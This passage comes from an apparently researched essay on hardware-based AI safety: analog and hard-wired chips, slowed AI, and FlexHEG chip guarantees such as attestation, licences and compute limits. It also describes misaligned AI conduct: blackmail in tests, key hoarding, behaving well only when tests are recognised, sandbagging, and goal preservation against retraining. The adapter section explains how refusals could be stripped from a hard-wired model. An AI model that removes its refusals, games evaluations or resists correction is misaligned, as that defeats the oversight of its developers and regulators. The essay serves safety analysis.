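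On the other hand, digital hardware didn't prevent any of the shifts that Kadadekar and Kaya found. A digital model behaves repeatably only while its weights and software stay the same, and the people who quantize a model often aren't the people who tested it. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random. If a model refuses a request 95% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer at least once. The operator of a digital model can switch this randomness off, or record the random numbers and replay a conversation exactly, but nobody can replay the noise in an analog circuit.

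So the argument seems right if it means that digital hardware makes departures from the intended values easier to find and trace. It gives less reason to think that the model learned the intended values in the first place, because a model that learned to hoard keys instead would also do so very reliably on digital hardware.

### Models built into a chip

One way to stop a model's weights from changing is to build them into the chip. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, announced such a chip, the HC1, in February 2026. It contains Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* notes that the chip cannot run any other model. AMD has since bought Taalas for up to $2.9 billion, according to *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian news report.

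Taalas's HC1 is a digital chip that stores a model's weights in read-only memory and multiplies by them in the same place. The factory sets the weights through the pattern of the chip's metal. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) reports that Taalas can build a new model into the design by changing two layers of metal, and that the finished cards are ready in two months. Taalas says that training a model costs 100 times as much as making a custom chip for it. The next generation should hold 20 billion weights per chip, so a model with a trillion weights would need about 50 chips.

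An academic design shows what a revision might cost for a larger model. In Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, the model is OpenAI's GPT-oss 120B, which has about 120 billion weights, spread over 16 chips. With 4 bits, a weight has only 16 possible values, so the design gives each value its own region of the circuit and sends every input to the region for its weight. If inputs of 3, 4 and 2 have weights of 2, 2 and 5, the circuit calculates:

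2 × (3 + 4) + 5 × 2 = 24

The weights are encoded only in the routes of wires in a few upper metal layers, so a revision changes those layers and keeps the rest. Liu and colleagues, who simulated the design but did not manufacture it, estimate one-off costs of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later change of weights.

Liu and colleagues see a partial parallel with Hinton's mortal computation, because in both cases the model is paired with its hardware. But the two are nearly opposite in how easily the model can be copied. Every chip made from the same masks has the same weights, and the original file still exists, so a hard-wired model is easy to mass-produce and can also run on ordinary computers.

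Hard-wiring also makes any rounding errors permanent. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, his account of HC1, chief executive Bajic says that the chip mixes 3-bit and 6-bit weights, which makes its answers somewhat worse. In Kadadekar's study, the refusal rate of the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B was 13.64 points lower in a 3-bit version, with no loss of quality. The same may not happen to Llama 3.1 8B, but developers would want to check before paying for the masks.

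### What the owner can still change

The weights of an ordinary chatbot don't change while it talks to people either. What hard-wiring prevents is a later change by the developer, the owner, a thief or the AI itself. Much of the model's behaviour depends on other things:

- The prompt can change what a model does completely, as it did in Anthropic's blackmail tests.
- The first words of the reply matter too. Qwen2.5-3B almost never complied with Kaya's harmful requests when it began its own replies, compared with 18.0% when he wrote the first eight tokens.
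- A stored memory can make a change last. If a system saves notes and reads them at the start of each task, an instruction in the notes can influence it for years.
- Tools determine what the model can affect. A model that can only answer questions becomes more dangerous if its owner connects it to email or a bank account.

Hard-wired chips need writable memory for the conversation so far, so they can't easily do without prompts. HC1 also supports low-rank adapters, a standard way to fine-tune a model cheaply. An adapter leaves the original table of weights W alone and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B and A:

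output = W × x + B × (A × x)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. The smallest adapter has one column in B and one row in A, or 8,192 weights in total.

That may be enough to remove a model's refusals. In the models that Kaya studied, refusal depends mainly on a single direction in the internal activity, and he removed it from a copy of each model to produce his compliant openings. If u is that direction, as a vector of length 1, removing it from the output of W gives:

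W × x − u × (uᵀ × W × x)

This is an adapter of the smallest size, with B = −u and A = uᵀ × W. The owner of a chip that accepts adapters wherever this direction appears could therefore switch off most refusals without touching the hard-wired weights. Liu and colleagues' design doesn't yet support adapters, though they list this as future work. But the design stores in ordinary memory the table that turns each token into numbers, so someone who controls that memory could change the inputs to the fixed weights.

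### Fixing a bad goal in place

Hard-wiring preserves whatever training produced. If the key-hoarding agent were built into a chip, its developers might learn about the hoarding only after selling a million robots. On ordinary hardware, they could retrain the agent and send out new weights overnight. With hard-wired weights, they would need at least two months to make new chips and would then have to replace the old ones by hand. Anthropic changed its training after the blackmail tests, but a hard-wired Claude Opus 4 would keep its old tendencies for as long as anyone used the chip.

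An adapter might work as a patch, but developers would first need to find a change that corrects the goal, which is likely to be harder than removing refusals. Even changes that seem helpful can backfire. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that moving more blocks of weights from safety-trained models into versions without that training sometimes made those versions refuse fewer malicious requests. Even if the patch worked, removing it would restore the old goal.

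Whether hard-wiring is worthwhile depends on how confident the developers are. Let q be the probability that the model's goal is good. If the goal is good, hard-wiring prevents a harmful change that would otherwise happen with probability h. If it is bad, hard-wiring prevents a correction that would otherwise happen with probability c. If both outcomes matter equally, hard-wiring helps only when:

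q × h > (1 − q) × c

Suppose q is 0.9, h is 0.05 and c is 0.8. The left side is 0.045 and the right side is 0.08, so keeping the weights changeable is better. With the same h and c, fixing the weights would be better only if q were above about 0.94. Developers who can't reliably tell which goal a model has learned would struggle to justify that much confidence.

A badly aligned AI might also prefer to be hard-wired. Bostrom argued that most agents would want to keep their present goals, since an agent whose goals change will stop working towards the old ones. Retraining could change such an AI's goals, but its developers cannot retrain a model that is hard-wired into a chip, though they can still switch it off or replace it.

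## How much capability would be lost, and who would accept the loss?

A developer who builds AI on restricted hardware for the sake of safety may end up with a weaker product than its competitors sell. The restriction could then fail even if it works perfectly on every system that has it. The argument goes like this:

1. AI on restricted hardware is less capable than AI on the best hardware available.
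2. Some developers will use the best hardware if they can get it.
3. The AI they build will have the dangers that led people to propose the restriction.
4. Therefore, the danger remains unless someone also controls the unrestricted hardware.

The difference in the first premise is the capability gap. Kiener and colleagues accept that this gap exists at present. They ask whether people would put up with weaker AI in some fields to stop harmful abilities from emerging, but leave the question open. The answer depends partly on the size of the gap, which differs greatly between analog chips that run a trained model and analog chips that learn.

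### Where the gap comes from

Some capability would be lost in learning, because analog devices can't easily pool what they learn as identical digital copies can. Even training a single device is hard. Renaudineau, Diallo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability*, which deals with memristors, components whose conductance can be changed by a suitable voltage pulse. Changing a weight uses a lot of energy and wears out the component a little, and the new value then drifts. Backpropagation also has to send signals backwards through a circuit that normally carries them forwards.

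Engineers usually set a memristor by applying a pulse of more than a volt, reading the result, and repeating this until the conductance is right. Renaudineau and colleagues used a single weaker pulse, which mostly just lowers the conductance. This is enough because each weight is proportional to the difference between two conductances:

w ∝ G⁺ − G⁻

Lowering G⁺ reduces the weight, and lowering G⁻ raises it. The pulse usually moves the weight in the right direction, though not to an exact target, and it uses 460 times less energy than the usual procedure. The learning rules were variants of Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, which needs no backward signals.

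Low precision reduces capability even if the chip never learns. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron that sets each component to one of 16 conductances. With noise, writing errors and voltage loss in the wires, its sums are about as accurate as those of a digital chip with weights of between 3 and 4 bits.

Crossbars also suit only part of the work in a language model. They help when one of the two numbers in each multiplication stays the same, as a weight does. But a language model also compares each token with the ones before it, and both numbers in those multiplications change with every input. *Physical Foundation Models* (Wright, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that building the weights into a chip doesn't remove the need to move the numbers that change. The same should be true of storing the weights in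 a crossbar.

Finally, engineers have weaker tools for analog hardware. Software can give a digital chip a new task in moments, but according to Kiener and colleagues, someone often has to reconfigure analog hardware physically. Analog chips are also at a disadvantage because of what Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which research ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware. According to Wright and colleagues, transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, succeeded in large part because they suit graphics processors.

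### What analog chips can run so far

Physical analog chips can already run small networks almost as well as digital chips. Narayanan and colleagues used theirs to classify small photographs. *Demonstration of transformer based ALBERT model* describes an IBM chip that ran a small language model on seven tests of language understanding. *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* describes a larger network, a speech recogniser spread over five chips. In all three cases, engineers trained the network digitally and then wrote its weights to the hardware. In the photograph and speech tests, some calculations ran off the analog chips.

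| Task | Weights | Loss of accuracy on the analog hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 11 million | 0.43 points (95.96% instead of 96.39%) |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 11 million | 3.23 points (76.57% instead of 79.8%) |
| Language understanding | 7.1 million | 1.8% on average |
| Speech recognition | 45 million | 0.9%, according to Narayanan and colleagues |

The losses are a bit more serious than they look. In the photograph tests, the analog chip made 12% more mistakes than the digital version with 10 classes and 16% more with 100 classes. Small differences also add up over long tasks. If one AI gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98.5%, and any mistake ruins the task, the first completes 37% of 100-step tasks and the second 22%. Accuracy can also fall over time. The language model lost about 5% over 30 days because of drift, although recalibration reduced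 the loss to less than 1%.

These networks are also tiny by current standards. Wright and colleagues put today's largest models at about a trillion weights, roughly 22,000 times as many as the speech recogniser has. They say that no programmable analog chip of the crossbar type holds even 100 million. Digital AI products such as ChatGPT and Gemini write text and code and answer questions for more than a billion people.

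Storage may not remain the main obstacle. The chip from IBM and Micron holds 4.8 million weights per square millimetre because it stacks them in layers of flash memory. At that density, a trillion weights would take up about 0.2 square metres, the area of roughly three standard silicon wafers, compared with about 15 square metres at the density of the speech chip. However, stacking slows the new chip because it can use only one layer at a time.

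Analog noise may not be a big obstacle to running larger models either. *Analog Foundation Models* (2025) reports on two language models that engineers trained further to tolerate simulated analog noise, including Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion weights. The adapted models did about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights, a level of precision that many people already accept on their laptops. The training also made the models suitable for low-precision digital chips, so they are as easy to copy as any other model.

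The gap is far wider for chips that learn. In their main experiment, Renaudineau and colleagues trained memristors to help tell four species of bear apart. An ordinary network, already trained and running in software, reduced each photograph to 32 numbers, and the memristors learned only the last two layers. Their two forward-only methods reached 89.5% and 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same kind of devices. The trained networks stayed accurate for at least a month.

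The largest array had 8,064 memristors, enough for 4,032 weights because each weight needs two. Ordinary software also did the multiplications, using conductances the researchers had measured. In a simpler test with one layer, the circuit did the multiplications itself, but software still worked out how to change the weights. Accuracy averaged 69.5% across five runs, ranging from 65.3% to 76.7%.

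A trillion-weight model has about 250 million times as many weights as the largest of these arrays could hold. Anyone who wants AI that learns on its own device, and is therefore hard to copy, must accept a much larger loss of capability than someone who wants an efficient chip for a finished model.

### Would energy savings persuade anyone to switch?

Large enough energy savings might persuade companies to switch to analog hardware even if they had no interest in safety. The advantages that engineers have measured in crossbars so far are fairly modest. The chip from IBM and Micron performs 4.2 trillion operations per joule. A multiplication and the addition that follows it count as two operations, so each pair costs:

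2 ÷ (4.2 × 10¹²) ≈ 0.48 picojoules

Wright and colleagues assume that a good digital processor uses about 1 picojoule per weight, which they call generous to the digital side. Other analog chips in Narayanan and colleagues' comparison reach about 20 trillion operations per joule, which would make them about ten times as efficient as that digital processor. These figures cover only the analog part of the work, at fairly low precision.

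Some laboratory devices use less energy on small tasks. *Perovskite Neuromorphic Engine for Transformer Architectures* reports that one transformer block used 0.09 millijoules per operation, compared with 5.37 on a graphics processor. *Chip‐Level Voltage Controlled Magnetic p‐Bits Array with Variation Compensation* reports a nearly tenfold reduction for a chip that computes with random magnetic bits. The chip's designers also developed a way to cancel out the differences between components that would make a learned network hard to copy.

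Much larger energy savings are possible in theory. *Implementation of transformer-based LLMs with large-scale optoelectronic neurons* (Na, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analyses a design about 2 by 3 centimetres that would run GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, at 74 trillion operations per joule. Wright and colleagues consider a glass rod whose internal structure would encode the weights and bend pulses of light accordingly. They estimate that a trillion-weight model would use about 100 microjoules per pass through the network, compared with 1 joule on digital hardware.

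The energy advantage of the glass would grow with the size of the model, because most of the energy goes into producing the light and reading it at the other end, and the width of the rod increases more slowly than its volume. Wright and colleagues estimate that energy use rises with the cube root of the number of weights, so a model 1,000 times larger would need 10 times the energy in glass, compared with 1,000 times on digital hardware. They stress that nobody has a detailed engineering design for such a device, and that their figures for the surrounding equipment could be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Training a model for it is also an unsolved problem.

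Companies also claim large energy savings. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Unconventional AI says that its chips, based on interacting oscillators, could in theory reduce energy use by up to 1,000 times, but its first image generator ran only in a software simulation of those chips. The Chinese company Anatrix has a physical chip, the AX100, which turns a matrix equation into a circuit and reads off the answer when the circuit settles. *Китай представил чип, способный обойти GPU в сотни раз по эффективности* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the chip solves an equation in less than 100 nanoseconds and draws about 80 milliwatts, or at most about 8 billionths of a joule per equation.

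The AX100 could matter for training. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world’s first fully integrated analog chip* reports that, in the company's tests on two AI models, a method that used the chip cut the computation needed to update the weights by 92% and 56%. According to the Russian report, researchers at Peking University had improved the precision of such analog calculations from about one part in a hundred to one in ten million. Low precision may therefore not be a permanent weakness of analog hardware, though training a large model requires much more than solving equations quickly.

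A company's decision to switch chips depends on how much it would lose from having a weaker model. Suppose it earns $100 from a model and spends $10 of that on electricity. Chips that cut electricity use by 90% would save $9. If the weaker model loses more than $9 in revenue, the company is better off with its old chips, even if the new ones are free. The calculation changes if the company can't get more power, because chips that need a tenth as much would let it serve ten times as many customers from the same power connection. Wright and colleagues report that AI in data centres already demands 44 gigawatts worldwide and that forecasts exceed 150 gigawatts by 2030, so power shortages may become common.

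Designers of digital chips are pursuing the same energy savings as designers of analog chips. *Hardwired*, a newsletter article about Taalas, says that modern AI chips spend about 90% of their energy on moving data. Suppose a processor uses 100 units of energy per answer, 90 for moving data and 10 for arithmetic. A digital chip that avoided moving data would use 10 units, and an analog chip that also halved the energy used for arithmetic would use 5. Most of the saving would come from keeping the weights where the chip uses them, which doesn't require analog components.

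Taalas's hard-wired chip, for example, reportedly uses about a tenth of the power of graphics processors running the same model, according to Wright and colleagues. A company needn't give up the ability to change models to save energy. IO+'s *EUCLYD takes aim at Nvidia with 100x more efficient AI chip* (2026) reports that the Dutch start-up's first programmable chip has run a complete language model. The chip uses 4.1 picojoules for each multiplication and addition, and the company expects less than 1 with newer manufacturing. That is more than the analog chips use for the calculation itself, but EUCLYD estimates that its full system will be about 100 times better than leading competitors in energy use and cost per token. Both companies' figures need to be confirmed by independent tests.

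Energy prices might therefore lead to the use of analog chips, but these would probably be chips that run weights from a file. Because a file can be copied, they would bring little of the safety benefit that Kiener and colleagues expect from limited copying.

### Requiring analog hardware for the most dangerous uses

If companies won't switch to analog AI on their own, governments could require it for a few uses. Kiener and colleagues suggest advanced robotics, biotechnology, research that relies heavily on simulation, and work on artificial general intelligence.

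The loss of capability would vary a lot between fields. A robot has to react quickly and run on a battery, and some of its tasks, such as recognising objects, may need only a small network. Analog hardware might be good enough for these tasks, or even better than digital. Researchers working on general intelligence, however, want to build the most capable system they can. A chip that holds only 100 million weights would prevent most of the work that raises concerns about their field, so for them the requirement would be close to a ban.

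Restricting one use of AI is also hard when the same model has many uses. A general-purpose digital model that helps people write software might also be able to help design a virus. A rule that biologists must use analog AI would do little if they could ask an ordinary chatbot the same questions. The rule would have to cover any model with the dangerous ability, whatever its developer says it is for.

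Still, the capability-gap argument goes too far if it means that a restriction is useless unless everyone follows it. Suppose there are ten developers, and each has an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster, which makes the total risk about 18%. If eight of them switch to hardware that removes the risk, the total falls to about 4%. But the developers who agree to switch may be the ones who were already careful. If those eight had a 1% chance each and the other two had 10% each, the total would fall only from about 25% to 19%. The other two might also take more risks once they had more of the market to gain. A voluntary restriction can help somewhat, but it helps least if the danger comes mainly from a few reckless developers.

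A restriction that only some developers follow looks worse if safe AI has to protect people from dangerous AI. A weak analog system would be of limited use against a much stronger digital one, so the careful developers would have given up some of their ability to respond.

### What if analog hardware catches up?

If analog hardware could match digital hardware, developers would lose nothing by switching. But an analog AI as capable as the best digital AI could also deceive people, find weaknesses in computer systems or help someone make a weapon. If analog AI had been safe only because it was less capable, it would no longer be safe.

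Restricted hardware that worked only by making AI weaker would have to leave it capable enough to satisfy developers but too weak to be dangerous. This is easy for speech recognition but may be impossible for protein design, because the same skill could produce a medicine or a toxin.

Limits on copying could still hold as an AI becomes more capable, although the AI would also get better at resisting shutdown. The strongest version of the proposal therefore relies on these limits. It needs analog hardware that can both learn on the device and compete with digital AI, and current hardware is very far from this.

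Wright and colleagues show how the gap might even reverse. They think devices such as the glass rod could plausibly support models with 10¹⁵ or even 10¹⁸ weights. At 8 bits each, 10¹⁸ weights would take up an exabyte, and reading them once over a connection of a trillion bits per second would take about 90 days. The graphics processors for such a model would fill a 17-metre cube. An AI of this size could hardly escape to ordinary computers, but it might be far more capable than any AI today. Its manufacturer could also make more copies from the same design, as Taalas can with its chips.

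Neuromorphic hardware could create another problem if it became cheap. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Rager and Webster discuss networks of nanowires that assemble themselves. A manufacturer puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface, where they settle into a random tangle and electrical signals can pass between them where they cross. No two devices are the same, which might appeal to anyone who wants AI to be hard to copy, but making them doesn't take the precise patterns, clean rooms and expensive machines that ordinary chips require.

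Rager and Webster worry that benchtop machines or kits might one day let hobbyists produce such hardware. Many more people could then experiment with advanced AI, any of them could act recklessly, and governments would find it harder to monitor progress. They compare this with existing concerns about biosafety and 3D-printed weapons. They also expect companies to put capability ahead of safety if the technology becomes profitable. In a 97-page review of neuromorphic computing, they found one paragraph on the danger of misaligned AI.

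This danger seems remote. Rager and Webster acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to control the way these networks rewire themselves, and that the networks mostly have short-term memory. They expect engineers to train them with an external digital device, which the network would no longer need after training. If so, anyone training a powerful nanowire AI would probably still need a powerful digital computer, which would be easier to notice than a drop of liquid. The concern about manufacturing also applies to more practical analog hardware, since Anatrix says factories can make the AX100 with mature processes.

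### Running a highly capable AI slowly

One proposal accepts high capability and tries to make it safe by slowing it down. *Slowed ASI*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), starts from Bostrom's distinction between three ways to be superintelligent: thinking better, thinking faster, and having many agents work together. It combines them in a rough formula:

total intelligence = quality × speed × number of agents

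If people slowed a system enough, they could improve the quality of its work while keeping its overall capability under control. The post imagines a plant that takes 30 to 40 years to produce a theory as good as Einstein's relativity. There would be little danger of it overtaking anyone, and people would have plenty of time to check its work.

To keep the AI slow, the post suggests running it on materials that can't be sped up beyond some limit, such as DNA, enzymes or oscillating chemical reactions. Developers would first train the AI on fast digital hardware, then move it to the slow material to finish its development. The slowness would be one of several layers of protection.

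A commenter objected that it would be easier to slow down an ordinary computer. The advantage of the unusual material would then have to be that the AI couldn't speed itself up or spread to other machines. The commenter thought the AI might still write a version of itself for ordinary hardware, though having to do so would be a large obstacle to a takeover. The commenter also doubted that proposals to start again with a safer kind of AI would have much influence when progress was already fast.

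The post's author agreed that ordinary computers could work in theory and would be a good way to test the idea, but worried that better algorithms might make even old computers think faster than people, perhaps by running something like GPT-4 on 1980s hardware. A simulated slow environment might also be easier to escape from. The point about escape seems stronger, because better algorithms would also get more thinking out of each chemical reaction, and the operator of a digital computer could respond with longer pauses.

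The plan to train on fast hardware weakens the proposal considerably. During training, the developers would have a fast version of the AI, or at least most of one, and would need some other way to keep it safe. Afterwards, they would have to delete its file and convince others that they had.

The formula also leaves out the difference between speed and quality. A chess grandmaster who makes one move a month will still beat a novice who has a month to think about each reply. Extra time helps the people in charge only if they can eventually understand what the AI is doing. A slow AI could give them a design with a hidden flaw that they would not find in a year. Running many copies could also make up for low speed, since a thousand agents at a thousandth of the speed do the same total amount of work. Chemical computers might make this easy, because a test tube can hold an enormous number of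 molecules reacting at once.

Making an AI safer by slowing it down would greatly reduce how much it could do. At a thousandth of its normal speed, an AI would take about 19 years to do a week's work. A developer might accept that for a few very important questions, such as how to make faster systems safe, but not for a product that has to compete with ordinary AI.

The author suggests an experiment that needs no new hardware. A less capable model would run fast and try to supervise a more capable model running slowly, on a task where supervision would be difficult or impossible at equal speeds. Repeating this at several speeds would give some idea of how much extra time helps a weaker supervisor. If the supervisor still missed serious mistakes with a thousand times as long to look for them, slower hardware would probably not help human supervisors much either.

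## What rules can a chip enforce on the AI that runs on it?

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip that reports on or limits how people use it. The fastest digital chips can have one, so controls on AI don't require analog or slow hardware. A chip with this mechanism might require a permit for a large training run, or run only models on an approved list. But the chip can enforce a rule only if it can detect violations.

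### The FlexHEG design

The most complete design of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt or block it. If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys inside and can also blow many microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip.

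The rules are software. Changing them might require the signature of the chip's owner, a regulator or several governments, depending on the configuration. The design would be open source, since rival states would have to trust it.

David Dalrymple, who had the original idea, wanted chips to enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now doubt that early versions could do this, partly because many safety properties are too vague for a chip to check by itself. They also describe a milder use, in which the chip only produces evidence and people decide how to respond.

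### Attestation

Attestation is a signed report by a chip of what it is running. It relies on a hash, which is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing even one weight in the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. A check on a model could work like this:

1. The guarantee processor calculates the fingerprint of the weights as they load.
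2. It signs the fingerprint with a private key that never leaves the chip. It includes a random number that the inspector has just sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The inspector confirms the signature with the matching public key and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved models.
4. If the fingerprint isn't on the list, the inspector knows that the model isn't approved. A chip that enforces the list would also block the model from running.

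NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, already offers a more limited version. According to an NVIDIA technical post, the company's Fleet Intelligence service collects measurements signed by the chip. A remote service compares them with reference values from when NVIDIA built the firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) and returns a pass or a fail. The measurements cover the chip's identity and configuration, not the AI model. If a chip fails the check, the operator sees the result on a dashboard, but the monitoring software cannot change anything on the machine.

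The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have worked on records of how a model was trained. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes EQTY's method. Keys in the hardware sign a record of the software that the machine starts with, and another key signs any code or data that arrives later. An auditor with the full logs can then confirm which program produced the model. The method can verify training but not control it, because a developer can still train another model with different software and keep no record.

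Fingerprints would help with the quantized models that lost much of their tendency to refuse, because a 4-bit copy has a different fingerprint from the original and would need its own approval. However, a copy with a harmless correction would also need its own approval.

### Licences that expire

A usage licence is a signed file that lets a particular chip operate until a certain date, perhaps with a limit on the amount of computation. The chip checks the signature using a public key in its memory, the serial number against its own, and the expiry date against its clock. If any check fails, the chip can stop working or switch to stricter rules, such as running only in small groups of chips.

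Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator could renew a licence only after auditors have seen evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules. This would give the regulator some control over future use. They think new firmware might be enough to do this on existing chips, although the manufacturer would have to sign it.

The length of the licence determines how much someone can do after losing permission. Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of how often a chip might have to install an update to keep working. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a regulator withdraws its permission just after a renewal. In the remaining 90 days, the chips can still perform:

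10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. With weekly licences, the company could perform only about 6 × 10²⁴. The disadvantage of short licences is that if the licensing office failed for a week, every chip it covers could stop.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip can't simply report its own position, because its owner could feed it a false satellite signal. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on delay. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message. The chip replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light:

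distance ≤ speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

If a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, because light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal has to go both ways. Shenzhen, where vendors have openly sold restricted NVIDIA chips, is about 2,500 kilometres away. The round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds, or about 25 through optical fibre, which slows light by a third.

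A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because the network may be busy. The test can confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is in a forbidden country. A FlexHEG chip could deal with this by operating only when it confirms that it is close enough to an approved landmark. Petrie and colleagues say the method is usually precise only to the level of a country. A chip could also delay its replies on purpose, so that their timing confirms only that it is in the right region.

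### Limits on communication and computation

Training the largest models takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A limit on communication could therefore prevent large training runs while allowing smaller jobs. Each guarantee processor would have a list of approved partners and encrypt its data so that only they could read it. It would also cap the amount of data leaving the group and hold back any excess.

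Suppose two groups of chips train copies of a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, and exchange a full set of weight changes (2 terabytes) after every step. A fast network card moves 100 gigabytes per second, so each exchange takes 20 seconds. If the chips capped the connection between the groups at 1 gigabit per second, each exchange would take about 4.4 hours, and the exchanges for 100,000 steps would take about 50 years instead of 23 days. The cap would hardly affect people using a finished chatbot, because the same connection could carry about 20,000 thousand-word answers per second. Training methods that exchange results less often would make the cap less effective, so regulators would have to adjust it over time.

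Encryption could also make a digital model hard to copy. Petrie and colleagues propose that chips encrypt a model's weights before sending them out, possibly so that only particular other chips can decrypt them. A thief or the AI could still send the file elsewhere, but it would be useless without an approved chip. This would provide much of the protection that Kiener and colleagues hope to get from analog hardware. The developers could still make identical copies, including backups, so the AI would have less reason to resist shutdown than if nobody could copy it.

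The amount of computation behind a model is harder to measure, because no single chip performs all of it. Petrie and colleagues propose that each guarantee processor attach a signed receipt to the results it passes on. If three chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10²⁴ operations, the final receipt shows 9 × 10²⁴. To keep the details private, it could state only that the total is below 10²⁵. A chip that enforces this limit would block any operation that takes the total above it.

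Receipts could also help show that a secret training run did not happen. If an operator's receipts and idle time add up to the full capacity of its chips, those chips had no capacity left for secret work. For this to hold, each piece of work would have to be counted only once.

Training data is a more serious problem. A developer could distil a large, undeclared model into a small one, and the small model's receipts might not include the computation that produced its training examples. Petrie and colleagues consider this problem open but probably solvable.

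### What already exists

Many of the parts needed for FlexHEG are already in use. With secure boot, a chip starts only if its manufacturer has signed the firmware, and rollback protection blocks older versions. Trusted execution environments are protected areas of a processor that provide evidence of which program is running. Some network cards can run their own programs and encrypt the data passing through them. A FlexHEG prototype measures a chip's power use, which is hard to fake without altering the hardware.

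The complete system is still a proposal. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, only four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US standard that covers physical tampering with cryptographic equipment. None was an AI chip, and an enclosure for one would have to let out far more heat. Engineers also need to develop the system for counting operations across many chips and software that can check complicated rules without exposing a developer's secrets.

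Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Developers would then need 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the older chips they use for the most advanced AI. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, the replacement would have finished between late 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, so they are interested in replacing the network card instead. It already handles the data that passes between machines, and a company other than the chip's manufacturer can make it.

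### Which properties a chip can check

If the enclosure and the keys are secure, a chip's ability to enforce a rule depends on whether it has something to measure and something to compare it with:

| Property | What the chip would measure | What it would compare this with | Can it check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the model | Fingerprint of the weights | List of approved fingerprints | Yes, for an exact file |
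| Location | Reply time to a landmark | Longest time allowed | Roughly, usually to within a country |
| Amount of computation | Operations recorded on receipts | Limit on the total | Probably, though counting across many chips is only a proposal |
| Training code used | Fingerprints of the code that was loaded | Approved program | Yes, if the record is complete |
| Good goals | No accepted measurement | No agreed standard | No |

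The first four properties are easier to check because people can agree on a procedure in advance. Two inspectors who calculate the fingerprint of the same file will get the same result. There is no similar procedure for determining a model's goals from its trillion weights, let alone for judging whether those goals are good.

Knowing how developers trained the model doesn't help much. Petrie and colleagues say that it may become possible to verify which goals a model was trained to follow, for example by confirming that its developers used a particular "constitution", a written set of principles, but that this is difficult because models "may not have precisely defined goals". Even a perfect check would only establish the training objective. For the agent in Langosco and colleagues' maze, the records would correctly show that its only reward came from opening chests, even though it hoarded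 keys.

Petrie and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with users' intentions. Someone who looks for weaknesses in a computer system may want to repair or exploit them, and the chip performs the same calculations either way.

### Requiring a safety certificate

Chips could still constrain goals indirectly. Examiners could test each model and, if they judged its goals safe, sign a certificate containing the model's fingerprint. Chips would then refuse to run any model without a valid certificate. The chips wouldn't have to assess goals, because the examiners would already have done so.

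The chips would block models with dangerous goals no more reliably than the certification tests detect them. If the tests miss 5% of such models, then for every 100 that developers submit, the examiners approve 5 and the chips run them.

The chips would still make a big difference if developers were inclined to ignore the examiners. Suppose that without enforcement, developers would run 20% of the models that failed. Then 19 of the 95 dangerous models that the tests caught would run, along with the 5 that passed, for a total of 24. Enforcement reduces that total to 5, and reducing it further requires better tests.

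Even 5% could be a serious problem. An approved model can run on every chip that accepts the certificate, so a single mistake might put the same dangerous goal into a million machines. A developer could also adjust a rejected model slightly and submit it again. If each version had an independent 5% chance of passing, one of 14 versions would pass about half the time:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

Examiners could limit the number of attempts, or treat a failed test as a reason to look harder at the next version.

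The true rate might also be much worse than 5%, because a model could behave well only when it recognises a test, as Claude Haiku 4.5 often did in Anthropic's scenarios. Chips could make some kinds of cheating harder. Petrie and colleagues describe tests in which the examiners never see the weights and the developer never sees the questions, which makes it harder to train a model to pass. Researchers have built a prototype with existing hardware. A chip could also run tests at intervals during training and stop if the model became too capable. But Petrie and colleagues say that making tests work on models trained to underperform is a very difficult open problem.

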